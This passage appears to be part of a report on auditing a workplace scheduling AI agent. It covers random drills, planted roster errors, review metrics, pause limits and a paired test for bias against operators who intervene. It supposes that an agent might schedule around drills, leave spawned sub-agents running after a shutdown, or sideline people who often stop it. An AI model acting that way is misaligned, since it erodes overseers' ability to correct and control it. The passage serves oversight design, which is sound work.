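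The auditor should run drills at random times. At the water plant, five drills at random hours would have about an 81% chance of including at least one when nobody could step in (1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81). Fifty drills on weekday afternoons would not reveal the problem. The agent must not have access to the drill calendar, because it might schedule people around the drills even if nobody designed it to.

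The auditor should record how much time people had left in each drill as well as whether they passed, because passes alone are limited evidence, as in NuScale's simulator test. A plant would need to pass 59 random drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 5%, and most sites cannot run that many.

Supervisors need to practise stopping the scheduling agent. Reid and colleagues warn that if an agent has launched others to handle parts of its work, these can keep running after someone shuts it down. The drill should confirm that no new assignments go out and that staff know which roster to follow.

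### Planting errors for reviewers to find

If a supervisor has to approve the agent's rosters, the auditor can slip in a few that contain a known error, such as a night shift with nobody who can stop the pump. Software must intercept these rosters before they take effect, whatever the supervisor decides.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers on past near misses as well as invented errors. For a past case, the auditor first gives people plenty of time to establish the right answer, then checks whether reviewers catch the problem at their normal workload. If people find 90% of the errors when they have time but 60% on an ordinary day, how their work is arranged is probably a bigger problem than their skill.

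The audit should also include correct proposals, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to approve an AI agent's requests. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 29 of 120 with a display that gave them more information and organised it around the consequences. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 110 of 120 to 103, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

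If both differences are real, their importance depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, the better display would stop about three more of them but also block about 58 more legitimate requests. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a chemical plant but not for a delivery firm.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough result. If a team catches 16 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, so the auditor should keep them secret and replace them regularly.

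### What review records can show

Organisations can also automatically measure how long people spend on each review, how often they override the agent, and how long requests have been waiting. All three measures are easy to misread.

A short review may be careless or efficient. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants using a new display of an agent's work found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Review time is more useful for identifying approvals made too quickly for a real review, such as 40 complicated rosters approved in ten minutes.

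A low override rate is ambiguous, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, recommends comparing it with the machine's error rate. Suppose a careful check of a random sample finds that 4% of assignments are wrong, while supervisors override 0.5%. Even if every override corrects an error, supervisors are fixing only one error in eight. A higher override rate would not prove that they were overriding the assignments that were wrong.

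The age of the oldest request in the queue is easier to interpret, because the auditor can compare it with the time available at the intervention point. If someone must decide within 20 minutes and the oldest request has been waiting for 30, the approval step has already failed.

An agent's accuracy alone doesn't predict how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 1,000 tasks a day and five minutes per review, the first would need eight more hours of review a day than the second, or roughly one extra person.

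### Limits that pause the agent

Measurements protect people's ability to intervene only if something happens when the results are bad. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload for reviewers. When the workload exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The water company could set limits such as these:

| Measure | Limit | Response |
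|---|---|---|
| Planned coverage for the next 24 hours | Any gap | The software blocks the roster |
| Oldest request awaiting review | Half the time available | The agent stops making non-urgent assignments |
| Last ten planted errors | Fewer than eight caught | A second person checks each roster |
| Unannounced drill | One failure | Managers restore the previous staffing pattern until they find the cause |

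The limit on coverage should be a fixed rule. If the company instead charged the agent a notional £50 for each uncovered hour, the agent would leave an hour uncovered whenever that saved more than £50. The other limits will sometimes trigger by chance. A team that catches 90% of planted errors on average would catch fewer than eight out of ten about 7% of the time, so the response to a single bad result should be mild.

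Pausing the agent requires a safe fallback, as the robotaxis that stopped in traffic showed. The customer service agent in the Microsoft notice returns to the last working state if scheduling fails. Restoring an old staff roster could assign someone who is now on leave, so a named supervisor should check it before people follow it. The supervisor also needs the authority to cancel the agent's assignments and assign work by hand.

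### Testing for bias against people who intervene

An agent could also reduce oversight by giving critical tasks to people who rarely stop it. Suppose two operators are equally skilled, but one halted the automated system nine times in the past year and the other only once. If the agent tends to give the critical tasks to the second operator, the people most willing to intervene will gradually lose the chance to do so.

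Researchers have used similar comparisons to look for demographic bias. *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that picked software teams from real developer profiles and assigned tasks, in 3,000 team decisions. A developer's country and pronouns affected who was selected and what work they got, even after accounting for signs of expertise. The paper also describes an earlier study in which changing only a candidate's location could change the outcome. The three models are now old, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how current agents behave.

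To test for bias against people who intervene, the auditor creates realistic scheduling problems and makes two versions of each. In one version, an operator has often stopped the system, and in the other, the same operator rarely has. Everything else stays the same, including the operator's skill, qualifications, location and availability. The auditor decides beforehand which tasks count as critical, then compares how often the agent assigns the operator a critical task in each version.

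The number of assignments needed depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. If the operator receives the critical task at a rate of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, a standard formula gives the number for each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, the auditor needs about 385 assignments per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% requires about 1,560 per group, so a test with 385 per group could easily miss it.

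The formula treats the assignments as independent. Running one scheduling problem 385 times would mostly measure how consistently the agent answers that problem, so the auditor needs many different problems. Analyzing the two versions of each problem as a pair may reduce the number required.

An auditor could also estimate how much extra skill offsets a history of interventions when the agent assigns work. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*. They asked people and 21 language models to assign tasks to either a human or an AI worker, varying how accurate each worker was and how much the human would enjoy the task. They then calculated how many points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. For the human participants, it took about 3 points when the stakes were low and 6 when they were high.

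Most of the models changed their choices more with the stakes than people did. When the stakes were high, 11 of the 21 models effectively chose the more accurate worker every time. An auditor who runs a paired test using only minor tasks might therefore learn little about how an agent assigns critical ones.

The auditor should also use a copy of the real scheduling system, with ordinary-looking data and complete rosters, because the format of the test can affect the results. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier audits of demographic bias reached contradictory results even for the same models, possibly because they used different tasks or because some showed candidates one at a time and others showed them together. It also cites evidence that models give more desirable answers when a prompt looks like a test.

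### Why a difference does not show intent

If the agent gives fewer critical tasks to operators who often stop the system, the paired test shows that their record affects its choices, but not that the agent is trying to avoid interference. Each stop delays work, so an agent that minimises delays might avoid these operators for the same reason that it avoids slow vehicles. It might also have learned the pattern from old rosters in which managers preferred people who caused less trouble, or it might treat frequent stops as a sign of poor judgement.

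Further tests can separate some of these explanations. The auditor could remove the penalty for delays and see whether the difference disappears, or state in the records that an independent review had found every stop justified. If the agent still avoided these operators after several such changes, it would be more plausible that it was trying to avoid interference, but the auditor would need other evidence to establish this. The agent's written reasoning may offer clues, but Reid and colleagues caution that it does not always match what a model does.

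The company should correct the difference whatever its cause, because the effect on oversight is the same. The simplest remedy is probably to hide operators' intervention records from the agent, then repeat the test in case the agent can infer them from other data, such as output per shift.

A clean result would not rule out sidelining. The agent at the water plant treats all the night operators alike and still leaves the plant uncovered for 47 hours a week.

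### Objections to the audit

**Managers may game the measures.** A manager under pressure to raise coverage could certify the technician after an hour's training. The records would again show 168 hours of coverage, even though the technician might not be able to shut off the pump. Random drills would probably expose this, which is a good reason to use them alongside the records. Managers are also less likely to manipulate the figures if their bonuses don't depend on them.

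**Monitoring reviewers is surveillance.** An audit that times every decision could add to the pressure workers already face from algorithmic management, and might encourage them to look busy. The company could reduce the harm by reporting results by team, keeping individual records only briefly and ruling out their use in discipline. These measures help less at a plant with only one operator on duty at night, because that person's results are easy to identify. Workers should have a say in what the company collects, and in Europe the employer may also have legal duties to inform them and to protect those who override the software.

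If another qualified operator costs £40 an hour, covering the missing 47 hours a week would cost about £98,000 a year. Suppose one pump a year sticks at a random time, and an operator on site would always prevent the harm. The extra cover would then prevent an average of 0.28 incidents a year, which is worth the expense if an incident costs more than about £350,000. If the operator would succeed only half the time, an incident would have to cost twice as much to justify the cover. The company should first look for something cheaper, such as moving the maintenance to the day shift or training the technician properly.

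**People can make things worse when they intervene.** An operator may stop a process that was working correctly or choose the wrong remedy, so the auditor should judge whether each intervention was right and check what happened afterwards, rather than count every one as a success. Some drills should present a situation that people ought to leave alone. High intervention coverage is valuable only where stepping in would help. If the automatic system consistently does better than people at some intervention point, the company should consider removing the person from it and no longer holding them responsible for the outcome.

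### Who could run it

The team that built or operates the agent should not audit it alone, because the team has reasons to want a good result. In a large company, an internal safety or audit department could do most of the audit if it did not report to that team. Smaller companies could hire an outside auditor. Workers' representatives should take part too, since they are likely to know about jobs and absences that the records omit.

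The auditor needs access to:

- the agent's objective, rules, settings and logs, including earlier versions
- planned rosters, and records of where people actually were
- permission lists and training records
- a separate copy of the agent for the paired test
- the site, with permission to run drills and plant errors

The records and access needed for the audit may be split between organisations. The employer has the staff records and controls the site, while the software supplier may hold the agent's instructions and decide whether anyone can test a copy. An auditor with access only to the software could run the paired test but not calculate coverage, while one with access only to the workplace could find the uncovered nights but might not be able to explain why they were uncovered.

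Voluntary disclosure can leave out much of what an auditor would need. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies only sporadically report how much of their research they delegate to agents, and that each company uses its own measures. By their account, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Human review is therefore very selective, but outsiders cannot tell how many serious problems it misses unless errors are planted to test it. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to set a common reporting standard.

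A company buying a scheduling agent can write the auditor's access into the contract without waiting for such a standard. This access can include the right to test a copy after each update and to publish the results. The company should do this before the agent takes over the rosters, while it can still choose another supplier.
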